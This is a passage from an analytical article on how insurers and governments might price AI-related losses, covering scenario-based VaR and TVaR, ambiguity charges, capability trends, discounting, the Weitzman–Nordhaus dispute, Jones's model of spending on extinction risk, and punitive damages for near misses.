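**√(0.02 × 100² + 0.005 × 600² + 0.001 × 2,400² − 7.4²) ≈ $88 million**

The chance of losing more than $100 million is 0.6%, and the chance of losing more than $600 million is 0.1%. The 1-in-200 VaR is the smallest loss with no more than a 0.5% chance of being exceeded, so it is $600 million. The worst 0.5% of years consist of 0.1% that cost $2.4 billion and 0.4% that cost $600 million, so their average loss, the TVaR, is $960 million.

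### Why the price is nine times the expected loss

The insurer needs enough money to pay $600 million in a bad year. Customers' premiums cover the expected loss, and the insurer's owners have to put up the rest. If they want a return of 10% a year on that capital, the price before expenses is

**$7.4 million + 10% × ($600 million − $7.4 million) ≈ $67 million**

The risk load, the part of the price above the expected loss, is $59 million. Each firm pays about $67,000 for cover that costs the insurer an average of $7,400 a year.

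Most of the risk load comes from accumulation risk. If the firms' losses were independent and $1 million each, with the same total expected loss, the VaR would be only $15 million and the price about $8 million.

The 10% return is also an assumption. At 5%, the price would be $37 million instead of $67 million. Some insurers avoid choosing a return on capital by adding a share of the standard deviation to the expected loss, but they then have to choose the share. In this example, they would have to add about two thirds of the standard deviation to reach $67 million.

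### Errors in the list of scenarios

Suppose a second analyst adds a fire at the supplier's data centre, with a loss of $600 million and a chance of 0.5%, without noticing that the fire causes the long outage already on the list. The expected loss rises to $10.4 million, which is 41% too high. Because the VaR stays at $600 million, the price rises by only 4%, to $69 million, and an insurer that checked only the price would probably miss the mistake.

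Leaving out a scenario can do much more damage. If nobody had thought of the corrupted model, the estimated chance of losing more than $100 million would be exactly 0.5%. The VaR would be $100 million and the price $14.5 million. The insurer would hold less than a sixth of the capital because it had overlooked a 1-in-1,000 event.

Even a complete list of causes gives only a few points on the curve. A real failure could cost $250 million or $1.1 billion, but a simulation that draws only from the three scenarios will never produce either loss. Dutta and Babbel (2014), in *Scenario Analysis in the Measurement of Operational Risk Capital*, criticise a similar practice at some banks, which pooled the losses from their scenarios, sampled from the pool to get a capital figure, and then chose a number between that figure and the one from their real losses.

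The insurer can treat each of the three losses as the bottom of a range and draw a curve through the points. If it joins them with straight lines on logarithmic scales, the expected loss becomes $12 million, the VaR about $690 million and the price $80 million. But the analyst chose the shape of the curve between the points, and the curve still includes no loss above $2.4 billion.

### Why the price responds unevenly

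An analyst could easily be wrong about all three probabilities by a factor of three. The table below shows the price in each case, calculated from the VaR as before, from the TVaR, and from the VaR on the smooth curve.

| Probabilities | Expected loss | VaR | Price from VaR | Price from TVaR | Price from smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by three | $2.5 million | $100 million | $12 million | $44 million | $23 million |
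| As estimated | $7.4 million | $600 million | $67 million | $103 million | $80 million |
| Tripled | $22.2 million | $600 million | $80 million | $188 million | $195 million |

Dividing the probabilities by three cuts the original price by 82%, but tripling them raises it by only 20%. The expected loss changes in proportion to the probabilities, but the VaR can only be zero or one of the three scenario losses, so it either stays the same or jumps.

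Dividing the probabilities by three lowers the chance of losing more than $100 million from 0.6% to 0.2%. That is below the 0.5% limit, so the VaR drops to $100 million. Tripling them raises the chance of losing more than $600 million from 0.1% to 0.3%, which is still below the limit, so the VaR doesn't change.

Lowering every probability by 17%, far less than a factor of three, is enough to make the price drop abruptly from $66 million to $16 million. In the other direction, the price doesn't jump until the probabilities are five times as high, when it goes from $93 million to $273 million. No expert can reliably tell a 0.6% chance from a 0.5% chance, so the insurer should find these jumps before it quotes a price. The TVaR and the smooth curve both avoid the jumps, but they rely more heavily on the largest loss or on the shape of the curve.

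### Updating the probabilities with experience

The insurer can revise its probabilities as loss-free years pass or failures happen. Bayesian updating is a rule for combining an earlier estimate with new evidence. In a common version for event rates, the insurer treats the experts' estimate as if it came from *a* events in *b* years, and then adds its own experience:

**Updated frequency = (a + events observed) / (b + years observed)**

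The experts' combined frequency of 2.6% a year equals one event in 38.5 years. After five years without an event, the estimate falls to 1/43.5, or 2.3%. If an event happens in the first year, the estimate rises to 2/39.5, or 5.1%. If all three probabilities change by the same proportion, the price is $66 million after five years without an event and $73 million after an event in the first year.

The insurer has to decide how many years of loss data the experts' opinion should count as. If it treats their estimate of 2.6% a year as ten events in 385 years, an event in the first year raises the estimate only to 2.9%. No data can settle this choice at the start, but asking the experts test questions can help.

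The rule also assumes that all three probabilities should change together. A short outage is good evidence about the chance of short outages but weak evidence about the chance of a corrupted model. The rule also gives every quiet year equal weight, which makes sense if the risk is stable but not if the supplier replaces its models every few months.

Updating doesn't remove the jumps in the VaR either. With the weaker weight on expert opinion, the price falls from $66 million after seven years without an event to $16 million after eight, even though one more year without an event is weak evidence.

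### Adding scenarios to a record of ordinary losses

Banks have a less severe version of the insurer's problem. They record many small operational losses from failed processes, faulty systems, human error and outside events such as fraud, but few large ones. When banks calculated regulatory capital with their own models, they used scenarios to add artificial data points to these records. The rules that let banks use their own models for this have since ended, as Patrick Naim of Elseware, which works on scenario modelling, explains in the sponsored interview *Industrialising the challenge process*.

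Dutta and Babbel describe attempts to combine scenarios with recorded losses that produced capital figures of 1,000 times the bank's total value. Banks had treated the scenarios as if they were recorded losses too. If a bank with five years of data adds a $20 million loss that it expects once in ten years, the loss will appear to happen once in five. Adding a scenario that it expects every two and a half years makes that scenario look half as frequent as the bank believes.

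Dutta and Babbel avoid this with a method called change of measure. Suppose a bank has about 50 operational losses a year, and its scenario is a loss of between $15 million and $25 million once in ten years.

1. The bank fits one distribution to the number of losses a year and another to their size.
2. It simulates ten years, which gives about 500 losses, and counts how many fall between $15 million and $25 million.
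3. If there are none, it draws one loss from that part of the fitted distribution and adds it to the sample. If there is already at least one, it adds nothing.
4. It fits the size distribution again, using the enlarged sample, and calculates the capital it needs.
5. It repeats the simulation at least 10,000 times and takes the median capital figure.

The change of measure is the probability of a loss in the scenario's range after the adjustment, divided by the probability before it. A ratio of 1 means the bank's past losses already imply the scenario's frequency. A ratio of 10 means the bank has to multiply its estimated probability of such losses by ten to match the scenario.

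When the bank has several scenarios, it scales them all to the longest time span among them and adjusts for overlapping loss ranges. In Dutta and Babbel's example, one scenario is a loss of $29,000 to $147,000 once in 25 years, and another is a loss of $74,000 to $294,000 once in 20 years. Over 62 years, the longest span in their list, the bank should expect 2.48 losses from the first scenario and 3.1 from the second. About 63% of the first scenario's range lies inside the second's, so the bank looks for 3.1 + 0.63 × 2.48, or about 5, losses between $74,000 and $294,000.

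Adding the two is correct only if they are separate events with similar costs, and the formula provides no way to check this. The calculation also spreads losses evenly across each range, although small losses are usually more common than large ones.

Dutta and Babbel's method tends to raise capital because it adds losses when a scenario is more frequent than the bank's records imply, but removes none when it is less frequent. Even if the scenario and the records both imply one such loss in ten years, about 37% of simulated decades contain none and receive an extra loss, while nothing is removed from decades that contain two or more. Taking the median limits this bias.

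The choice of distribution is a bigger concern. Dutta and Babbel used five distributions to test 16 scenarios from a large financial institution. All five fitted the institution's recorded losses well enough to pass standard tests, but with all 16 scenarios included, the ratio for the most severe one was 2.7 under one distribution and 34 under another. They prefer the distribution that needed the least adjustment, which makes sense only if a bank trusts its scenarios. A high ratio could also mean that the scenario is nearly impossible, or that the risk is too large for the bank to carry alone.

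This method needs a good record of ordinary losses, so the insurer with 1,000 customers and no claims cannot use it. Dutta and Babbel warn that results may become unstable when the number of scenarios exceeds 5–10% of the number of losses per year. A bank that logs 200 payment errors by AI agents each year could add 10 to 20 scenarios at most. It would also have to assume that a failure at the supplier belongs to the same family of losses as an agent's everyday mistakes, which seems doubtful because the causes are so different.

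### The extra charge for ambiguity

Insurers often charge more when they don't trust the probability itself, a kind of doubt economists call ambiguity. Suppose three equally credible experts assess the AI supplier. One accepts the insurer's probabilities, another would divide them by three, and the last would triple them. Their average is 1.44 times the original probabilities, which gives an expected loss of $10.7 million and a price of $70 million. An insurer that adopts the most pessimistic view charges $80 million. The extra $10 million is an ambiguity charge, because the $70 million price already allows for the disagreement by averaging.

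*Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports a survey in which underwriters were told to price cover for an underground chemical tank, leaving out expenses and profit. The tank had a 1% chance of a leak that would cost $1 million, so the expected loss was $10,000. In some versions, the underwriters read that experts disagreed widely about the probability, or that the loss could be anywhere from zero to $2 million, but the best estimates stayed the same.

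| | Loss known | Loss uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on the probability | $17,500 | $24,400 |
| Experts disagree | $27,000 | $32,300 |

Disagreement about the probability raised the price by 54%, and both kinds of doubt together by 85%. Only 32 underwriters answered the questions about tanks, and fewer than a quarter of the companies approached took part, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Prices followed the same pattern for earthquakes and an unnamed risk.

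Ambiguity about the probability of a loss raises prices far more when losses happen together. Kunreuther and colleagues also describe a survey of actuaries from Hogarth and Kunreuther's *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (1992). The actuaries priced a warranty on 100,000 computers, each with a 1% chance of needing a $100 repair, so the expected cost was $1 a computer. When the faults were independent, the typical price was about $1.05 if the probability was known and $2 if it was ambiguous. When either all the computers would fail or none would, the typical price was $1.22 if the probability was known and about $11 if it was ambiguous. Between 14 and 22 actuaries answered each version. If 1,000 insured firms use the same AI supplier, their losses from its failure are much closer to the second case.

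The adjustment for an uncertain probability can be simple. In notes, one actuary multiplied a $100,000 loss by a probability of 35% and then by 1.25, labelled a confidence factor, to get $43,750. The same actuary charged $35,000 when the probability was well established. If the underwriter doesn't know that the higher figure includes this adjustment and adds another 25%, the customer pays 56% more than the expected loss. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that actuaries disclose their adjustments so that coworkers don't repeat them.

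Insurers may have good reasons to charge some extra. An insurer that goes bankrupt because it relied on the wrong estimate can't recover by being right on average in later years. When insurers compete for the same customer, the one with the lowest estimate tends to win the business, and that estimate is more likely than the others to be too low.

A later experiment gives weaker support for an ambiguity charge than its headline result suggests. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked 80 US insurers to price a $100,000 loss to a house. Compared with when two advisers agreed on a 1% chance of loss, one-year premiums were on average 25% higher when the advisers gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, and 30% higher when one said 0.5% and the other 2%.

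But the average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer that didn't mind ambiguity could also have charged 25% more. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this by subtracting the expected loss from each premium. In the ambiguous cases, however, the accepted manuscript subtracts $1,125 instead of $1,250 (1.25% of $100,000), which overstates the remaining charge by $125. Median premiums rose by 50% to 92.5%, which is more than averaging alone explains. The results therefore still suggest that insurers charge for ambiguity, but the average increase is a poor estimate of how much.

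Some doubts lead insurers to refuse cover rather than charge more. In interviews with Kunreuther and colleagues, reinsurers, who insure other insurers, said they would probably cover an unfamiliar risk or one on which experts disagreed, but they tended to decline at any price if they suspected the customer knew something important that they didn't. An AI supplier that withholds its incident records gives insurers this reason to refuse.

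### Pricing cover for AI agents from test results

Insurers can reduce ambiguity by testing the system they are about to insure. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues proposed a pricing formula for AI agents that uses test results in place of missing claims data:

**Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)**

The insurer estimates severity from the cost of past incidents, including similar ones that didn't involve AI, and from red teaming, in which testers try to make the system do damage. It estimates probability from trials that measure how often the agent fails in the conditions it will face at work. Exposure is how much the customer uses the agent. Ideally, the insurer could get this from the model provider's records, much as some car insurers monitor driving.

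The other factors adjust the result. A firm with better safeguards pays less, and a firm that uses its agent for financial services pays more than one that uses it to manage stock. Trout and colleagues cite nuclear and cyber insurance as precedents for large discounts. Nuclear insurers vary their prices by up to about 40% based on the findings of safety reports, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security.

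Suppose a customer's agent carries out 100,000 tasks a year, fails once in 50,000 tasks and causes $5,000 of damage each time. The expected loss is $10,000 a year. With a factor of 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for a risky sector, 1.3 for accumulation risk and a profit margin of 10%, the premium is about $17,300. These figures are illustrative, since Trout and colleagues don't supply values for the factors.

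Tests have an advantage over claims data because they apply to the customer's own system, in the version in use today. But an insurer would need about 150,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 50,000. That is realistic for a cheap task that a computer can check, but not if an expert must judge each answer. Red teaming has a similar limit, because the worst damage testers cause may not be the worst possible.

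The accumulation loading is the weakest part of the formula because it is the most uncertain, as Trout and colleagues acknowledge. They want specialist risk modellers to supply it. They believe accumulation risk from AI is currently low or manageable through exclusions, but expect this to change quickly. In the 1,000-firm example, the price is 9 times the expected loss with the original probabilities, 5 times with probabilities a third as high and 3.6 times with probabilities three times as high. No fixed multiplier fits all three cases, because the capital depends on everything else the insurer covers.

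Multiplying all the factors also gives the wrong discounts. Each of the 1,000 firms pays $67,000, so a 25% discount for good safeguards is worth about $16,700, more than twice the firm's expected loss of $7,400. But a firm's own safeguards may do nothing to prevent a failure at the supplier. An insurer would do better to calculate the charge for shared failures separately and add it to the price of the firm's own risks. Trout and colleagues present the formula as schematic, and an insurer could make this change and still keep the tests.

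### What limits, exclusions and catastrophe bonds change

An insurer can also lower the price by keeping less of the loss. The table below shows four arrangements for the 1,000 firms, using the original probabilities and assuming that each event costs every firm the same amount.

| Arrangement | Insurer's loss in the three scenarios | Expected loss | VaR | TVaR | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
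| Original cover | $100m, $600m, $2,400m | $7.4m | $600m | $960m | $67m |
| Limit of $300,000 per firm | $100m, $300m, $300m | $3.8m | $300m | $300m | $33m |
| Exclusion with a 1-in-4 chance of failing in court | As for the original cover, at a quarter of the probabilities | $1.9m | $100m | $340m | $12m |
| Catastrophe bond for losses between $100m and $600m | $100m, $100m, $1,900m | $4.4m | $100m | $460m | $14m plus the cost of the bond |
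| Government pays losses above $600m | $100m, $600m, $600m | $5.6m | $600m | $600m | $65m |

The limit halves the price because customers bear the losses above it, which come to $2.1 billion if the model is corrupted. Limits on specialist AI policies currently reach $50 million, according to Trout and colleagues, who think the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much.

A limit on the insurer's total payment per event works only if the policy clearly defines what counts as one event. After the attacks on the Twin Towers in 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether they counted as one event or two. If the 1,000 firms shared a limit of $300 million per event and a court decided that a long outage was two events, the insurer could owe $600 million. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies specify, for example, whether similar errors from one faulty dataset count as a single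 loss.

They also recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by a failure at the model provider, at least for now. A perfect exclusion would remove all three scenarios from the calculation, but the insurer has to show that the provider's model caused the loss rather than the customer's own software, which is often impossible without detailed logs. Many of the 1,000 claims would raise the same question, so one court ruling could make the insurer liable for most of the loss at once. That is why the table gives a price of $12 million for the exclusion rather than zero.

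A catastrophe bond transfers part of the loss to investors. They deposit money that the insurer can use if a specified event happens, and they receive interest in return. Here they deposit $500 million to cover losses between $100 million and $600 million. The bond lowers the rest of the price by about $53 million, so it is worth using if it costs less than 10.5% of the deposit each year. At 6% it would cost $30 million, and the total price would be $44 million. Dutta and Babbel suggest that scenario probabilities could help to price such bonds, but investors who distrust those probabilities will want their own ambiguity charge.

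The bond reduces the VaR to $100 million, but the insurer could still lose $1.9 billion if the model is corrupted. The TVaR of $460 million reflects some of that risk. The bond may also fail to pay when the insurer needs it. For example, if the contract requires an outage of at least three days, the bond pays nothing when the model stays online but gives customers wrong answers.

A government guarantee for losses above $600 million removes the event most likely to bankrupt the insurer. But if the insurer sets its capital by VaR, the guarantee lowers the price by less than $2 million, because the VaR was already $600 million. The price falls much further, from $103 million to $65 million, if the insurer uses TVaR instead.

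Kunreuther and colleagues describe a similar division of losses for earthquakes and leaking tanks, in which customers pay the first part, insurers or industry pools pay the next, and the government pays anything above a set amount. When few US insurers would cover leaking tanks, states set up their own funds, and one estimate put their implied premiums at a tenth of what commercial insurers would charge. Part of that gap may be the commercial insurers' ambiguity charge. But taxes on petrol distributors helped finance the funds, so the lower premiums don't prove the commercial price was too high.

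## Valuing losses that lie decades ahead

An insurer that sells one-year cover can raise its price or stop selling when the year ends. Other decisions are harder to revise. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't take it back, and a government writing AI safety rules wants to know what they would prevent over decades. For these decisions, multiplying a one-year figure by the number of years gives the wrong answer. The yearly chance of a loss may change, a dollar lost in 30 years is worth less than a dollar lost today, and the worst losses may be larger than anyone could pay.

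### When the yearly chance keeps rising

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If h₁ is the rate in the first year, h₂ the rate in the second, and so on, then

**Chance within n years = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)**

If the annual chance of the event stays at 0.1%, the chance that it happens within ten years is about 1%. If the annual chance starts at 0.1% and doubles every two years, the ten-year chance is about 7%.

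| How the rate changes from 0.1% | Rate in the tenth year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every two years | 0.004% | 0.3% |
| Stays constant | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Doubles every five years | 0.35% | 2.0% |
| Doubles every two years | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Doubles every year | 51% | 72% |

The first-year price is the same in all five cases, so an insurer can't tell from the market price of one-year cover which one is true. Past experience is a poor guide too, because even if the rate doubles every two years, the insurer has a 93% chance of seeing no loss in ten years. An insurer using the updating rule for loss-free years would then lower its estimate every year while the true rate rose. By the eleventh year the rate would be 3.2%, more than four times the average of the first ten.

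An analyst who doesn't know how the rate of losses will change can give each possibility a weight. If a constant rate, a rate that doubles every five years and a rate that doubles every two years get equal weight, the chance of a loss within ten years is 3.4%. About 70% of that comes from the fastest-growing case, so analysts should put most of their effort into deciding whether that case is credible.

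### How fast AI capabilities are changing

The obvious source for a growth rate is the measured progress of AI models. METR tracks a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates of how quickly the time horizon of the best models doubles.

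The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes a similar estimate for hacking tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether they mark the start of a faster trend.

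| Tasks and period | Doubling time | Implied growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Software tasks, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Software tasks, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Hacking tasks, estimated in November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Hacking tasks, estimated in February 2026 | 4.7 months | 6 times |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a scenario's inputs go out of date within months. SaferAI's models of AI-assisted cyberattacks describe the AI available in October 2025. If AISI's February estimate held for the year after that, the best AI in October 2026 could complete hacking tasks about six times as long.

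The trends are much less useful for looking ten years ahead, because extending them that far gives figures that are meaningless for a scenario. Doubling every 8 months for ten years would make the tasks about 33,000 times as long, and doubling every 4.7 months would make them almost 50 million times as long.

A single doubling time also understates the uncertainty in these measurements. When METR changed its set of tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, and GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%. METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of results, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

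Measured progress also depends on the success rate chosen. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's figures for two models released three months apart, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The length of task they completed half the time rose from 4.9 to 12 hours, but the length they completed 80% of the time rose only from 49 to 70 minutes. An analyst would see much slower progress in a scenario that needs a reliable agent than in one where an attacker can keep trying until something works.

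### Why capability is not a hazard rate

Doubling a model's capability does not necessarily double the chance that it causes a loss. Suppose an attack would take a human expert 20 hours. A model with a time horizon of 5 hours will seldom complete it, and one with a horizon of 20 hours will complete it about half the time. A longer horizon can then at most double the success rate. The hazard from this attack would therefore rise steeply and then level off, unless the number of attempts also increased.

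The number of attempts depends on people and on how AI systems behave. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) separates whether systems can take catastrophic actions from whether they would in practice. METR was only starting to explore ways to study the second question.

Tests also leave out obstacles that a real attacker would face. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes AISI's trials on simulated company networks. Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and an attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10. But the tests measured only what the models could do once inside the network, not how often they would get in. Defenders can use better models too, so the hazard could fall even as capability rises.

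Capability measurements are more useful for deciding when to revise a hazard rate than for calculating it. An insurer could ask its experts in advance how the rate would change if a model completed a given test, then make that change when a model completes it. Doubling the rate each time METR's time horizon doubles would wrongly treat a measure of skill as a measure of how often losses occur.

### Putting a future loss into today's money

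A loss that lies years ahead costs less today because money set aside now can earn a return in the meantime. If the return is r a year, a loss L due in t years has a present value of

**L / (1 + r)^t**

A loss of $1 billion due in 30 years is worth $552 million today at a 2% discount rate and $231 million at 5%. The rate matters more over 100 years, when the same loss is worth $138 million at 2% and under $8 million at 5%. An analyst can therefore make almost any distant loss look small by choosing a slightly higher rate.

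Over ten years, the hazard rate usually matters more. The table below shows the present value of the expected loss from an event that would cost $1 billion and can happen only once.

| Hazard rate over ten years | Discounted at 2% | Discounted at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.1% | $8.9 million | $7.7 million |
| Starts at 0.1%, doubles every two years | $62 million | $50 million |

Raising the discount rate from 2% to 5% cuts the value by 14% to 20%, while changing the assumption about the hazard multiplies it by more than six.

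An insurer can take its discount rate from what its investments earn. A government that compares costs today with harm to people in 2056 has to decide how much those people's losses should count. Economists commonly use a formula named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey:

**r = δ + ηg**

Here δ is the rate at which society discounts welfare simply because it comes later, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The parameter η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 2, doubling someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth a quarter as much to them.

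With δ at 1%, η at 2 and consumption growth of 2% a year, the discount rate is 5%. With growth of 0.5%, it is 2%. If consumption shrinks by 1% a year, the rate is −1%, and a $1 billion loss in 30 years is worth $1.35 billion today. A poorer society would feel the loss more than today's, so it makes sense to give up more than a dollar now to save a dollar then.

Uncertainty about growth lowers the discount rate further. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, gives a version of the formula that subtracts ½η²s², where s is the standard deviation of growth. If s is 2%, the rate falls by less than 0.1 percentage points. If s is 10%, a rate of 5% falls to 3%.

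Using one average discount rate for AI losses can be badly wrong, because the loss and the state of the economy may be connected. Suppose consumption in 30 years will be either twice or half what it is now. With δ still at 1% and η at 2, a $1 billion loss is worth $185 million today if it occurs in the rich economy and about $3 billion if it occurs in the poor one. A data leak during an AI-driven boom is an example of the first case, while a failure that wrecks the payment system and thereby makes the economy poor is an example of the second. The insurer's investments would probably also fall in value during such a crisis, so the $552 million it had set aside might not grow to $1 billion by the time it needed the money.

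### Weitzman's dismal theorem

These calculations all assume that the average over possible futures is finite. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that it might not be. Under the assumptions of his dismal theorem, a small chance of extreme disaster means society should give up an infinite amount today to be sure of one extra unit of consumption in the future.

Weitzman starts with an economist who doesn't know how widely future outcomes could vary and must estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. The true spread could be larger than the observations suggest. Averaging over all the possible spreads produces a fat tail, meaning the chance of an outcome shrinks more slowly than exponentially as the outcome gets worse. Meanwhile, the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

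The average value of an extra dollar has no limit because, as consumption keeps halving, that value rises faster than the probability of such a loss falls. After 10 halvings people consume about a thousandth of what they do today, and after 20 about a millionth. With η at 2, an extra dollar is worth a million times as much after 20 halvings as after 10. With a typical fat tail of the kind Weitzman describes, 20 halvings might be only a thousand times less likely than 10, so they would add about a thousand times as much to the average. Forty halvings would add far more again. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it thin enough to give the average a limit.

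An infinite answer is not useful, so Weitzman sets a floor on consumption, below which people die. He ties the floor to how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. If society values its survival at 100 times a year's consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. At 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1%. A 1-in-10,000 chance of hitting the floor adds about 1 to the average value of a future dollar in the first case and about 100 in the second. The average is now finite, but it depends heavily on the value society places on its survival, which nobody knows.

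### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, accepted the mathematics but disputed the assumptions. In a draft of his reply, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), he considers an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay it however small the chance of a collision. Nobody behaves this way, and Nordhaus concludes that extinction should count as extremely but not infinitely bad.

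He also points out that the theorem does not include policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they would make the expected loss enormous without affecting any decision about how much to spend.

Nordhaus then asks how fat the tail is in practice, using a simpler model in which each halving of consumption is less likely than the one before by a fixed factor. If each halving makes an extra dollar 4 times as valuable but is 8 times less likely, it adds half as much to the dollar's average value as the previous halving did, and the average stays finite. If each halving is only 3 times less likely, the average is infinite. In general, when each halving divides the chance by 2ᵃ, the average is finite only if *a* is larger than η.

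To estimate *a*, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Using a value of 3, he concludes that η would have to be at least 4 for the average value of a future dollar to be infinite, which is higher than economists normally assume. The correct threshold appears to be 3, because his formula needs the exponent of the probability density, but his data give the exponent of the cumulative distribution, which is larger by one.

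The correction matters because the tail looks fatter among the worst disasters. Nordhaus's estimate of *a* is 4.2 for all falls of at least 15%, but about 2.3 for the 30 largest, with a margin of error of 0.4. The lower estimate is uncomfortably close to 2, the value commonly assumed for η. None of these disasters was a collapse of the whole world economy, so the data cannot show how likely such a collapse is.

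Which side is right depends on whether the worst possible harm has a ceiling and how quickly the probability of a disaster falls as its severity rises. An insurer with a limit on every policy has a ceiling on its losses, so its expected loss cannot be infinite. Weitzman agrees that the problem largely disappears when a risk threatens only a small part of what someone owns. A government worried about the end of civilisation has no such limit, and any ceiling it chooses will largely determine the result.

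Weitzman has the better argument here. Nordhaus gives good reasons to reject infinity, but they don't determine which large number a government should use instead. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. Nordhaus's published reply, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), is also less sweeping than the dispute might suggest, because he finds no universal rule for when analysts should compare costs with benefits.

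### How much to spend on preventing extinction

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) caps the estimated harm by giving each life a fixed value. He starts with the $10 million that US government agencies typically use in safety decisions. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than annual GDP per person of about $85,000. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He accepts that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

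In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. The risk strikes once, at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the baseline. The person chooses spending to maximise

**value of consumption now + (1 − risk) × discounted value of life afterwards**

Spending can remove only part of the risk, and each extra dollar removes less than the one before:

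**Risk = unavoidable part + avoidable part × e^(−αx)**

Here x is spending and α is its effectiveness. The best level of spending satisfies a simple rule:

**Spending / consumption = responsiveness of risk × remaining risk × value of life**

Jones first assumes, cautiously, that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level, that the risk is 1%, and that a life is worth 180 years of consumption. On these figures, spending should be about 1.8% of GDP (0.01 × 1% × 180).

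The full model puts spending at 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Its baseline assumes that the risk of extinction is 1% without any spending, that half of this risk is avoidable, and that spending one year's entire GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. It gives no weight to future generations. The result is much higher than the cautious calculation's 1.8% because these inputs make the risk about 27 times as responsive to spending.

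| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% |
| Risk strikes after 5 years | 16.9% |
| Risk strikes after 20 years | 10.2% |
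| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5% |

Making the spending more effective can lower the best amount to spend, because a smaller budget then achieves most of the possible reduction in risk. Every result in the table is above 5%, but changing one input at a time doesn't show how quickly the best amount can fall to zero. With the other inputs at their baseline values, it is zero once the risk over the decade is below about 0.24%.

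That threshold falls between the two groups' estimates in the persuasion tournament, about 0.4% a decade for the AI experts and 0.05% for the superforecasters. Jones's model justifies spending 5% to 6% of GDP a year at the experts' estimate and nothing at the superforecasters' estimate.

Jones also runs the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. If the risk can be as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7%. Each run finds the best spending for someone who knows the inputs, but a government has to choose one budget without knowing them, so these averages are not quite recommendations.

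The weakest input is how effectively spending reduces the risk. Agencies have evidence on what people pay to avoid a risk of death, and surveys at least record what AI researchers think the risk is, but nobody has data on how much of an extinction risk a year's GDP would remove. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones said he couldn't say exactly what the right number was (Gilson, 2026). His model gives good reason to spend far more than a token budget on a risk near 1% if spending can reduce it, which the model can't show.

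### Charging for disasters that did not happen

Even if a government knew how much prevention was worth, an AI developer would have little financial reason to pay for it. In Noema, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The compensation would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance, and Weil calls such risks uninsurable. Further harm would cost the developer nothing, so the threat of being sued gives it no reason to prevent a larger disaster.

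In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes charging for these risks in advance through punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. If an AI system causes a harm that the developer can pay for, and the case is a near miss for a much worse one, the court would add a sum for the harm that did not happen. In a post, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil explains the calculation and says the aim is to make developers expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

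Suppose a developer's system has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, the loss would be $10 trillion and the expected loss $1 billion a year. The developer and its insurers could pay at most $500 billion, which gives an expected payment of $50 million a year and leaves $950 million a year that nobody would pay. Suppose also that the same weakness has a 1-in-50 chance each year of causing a smaller accident that ends in court. To make up the difference, the court would have to award

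**$950 million / 0.02 = $47.5 billion**

in punitive damages, whatever the smaller accident itself cost. These figures are illustrative.

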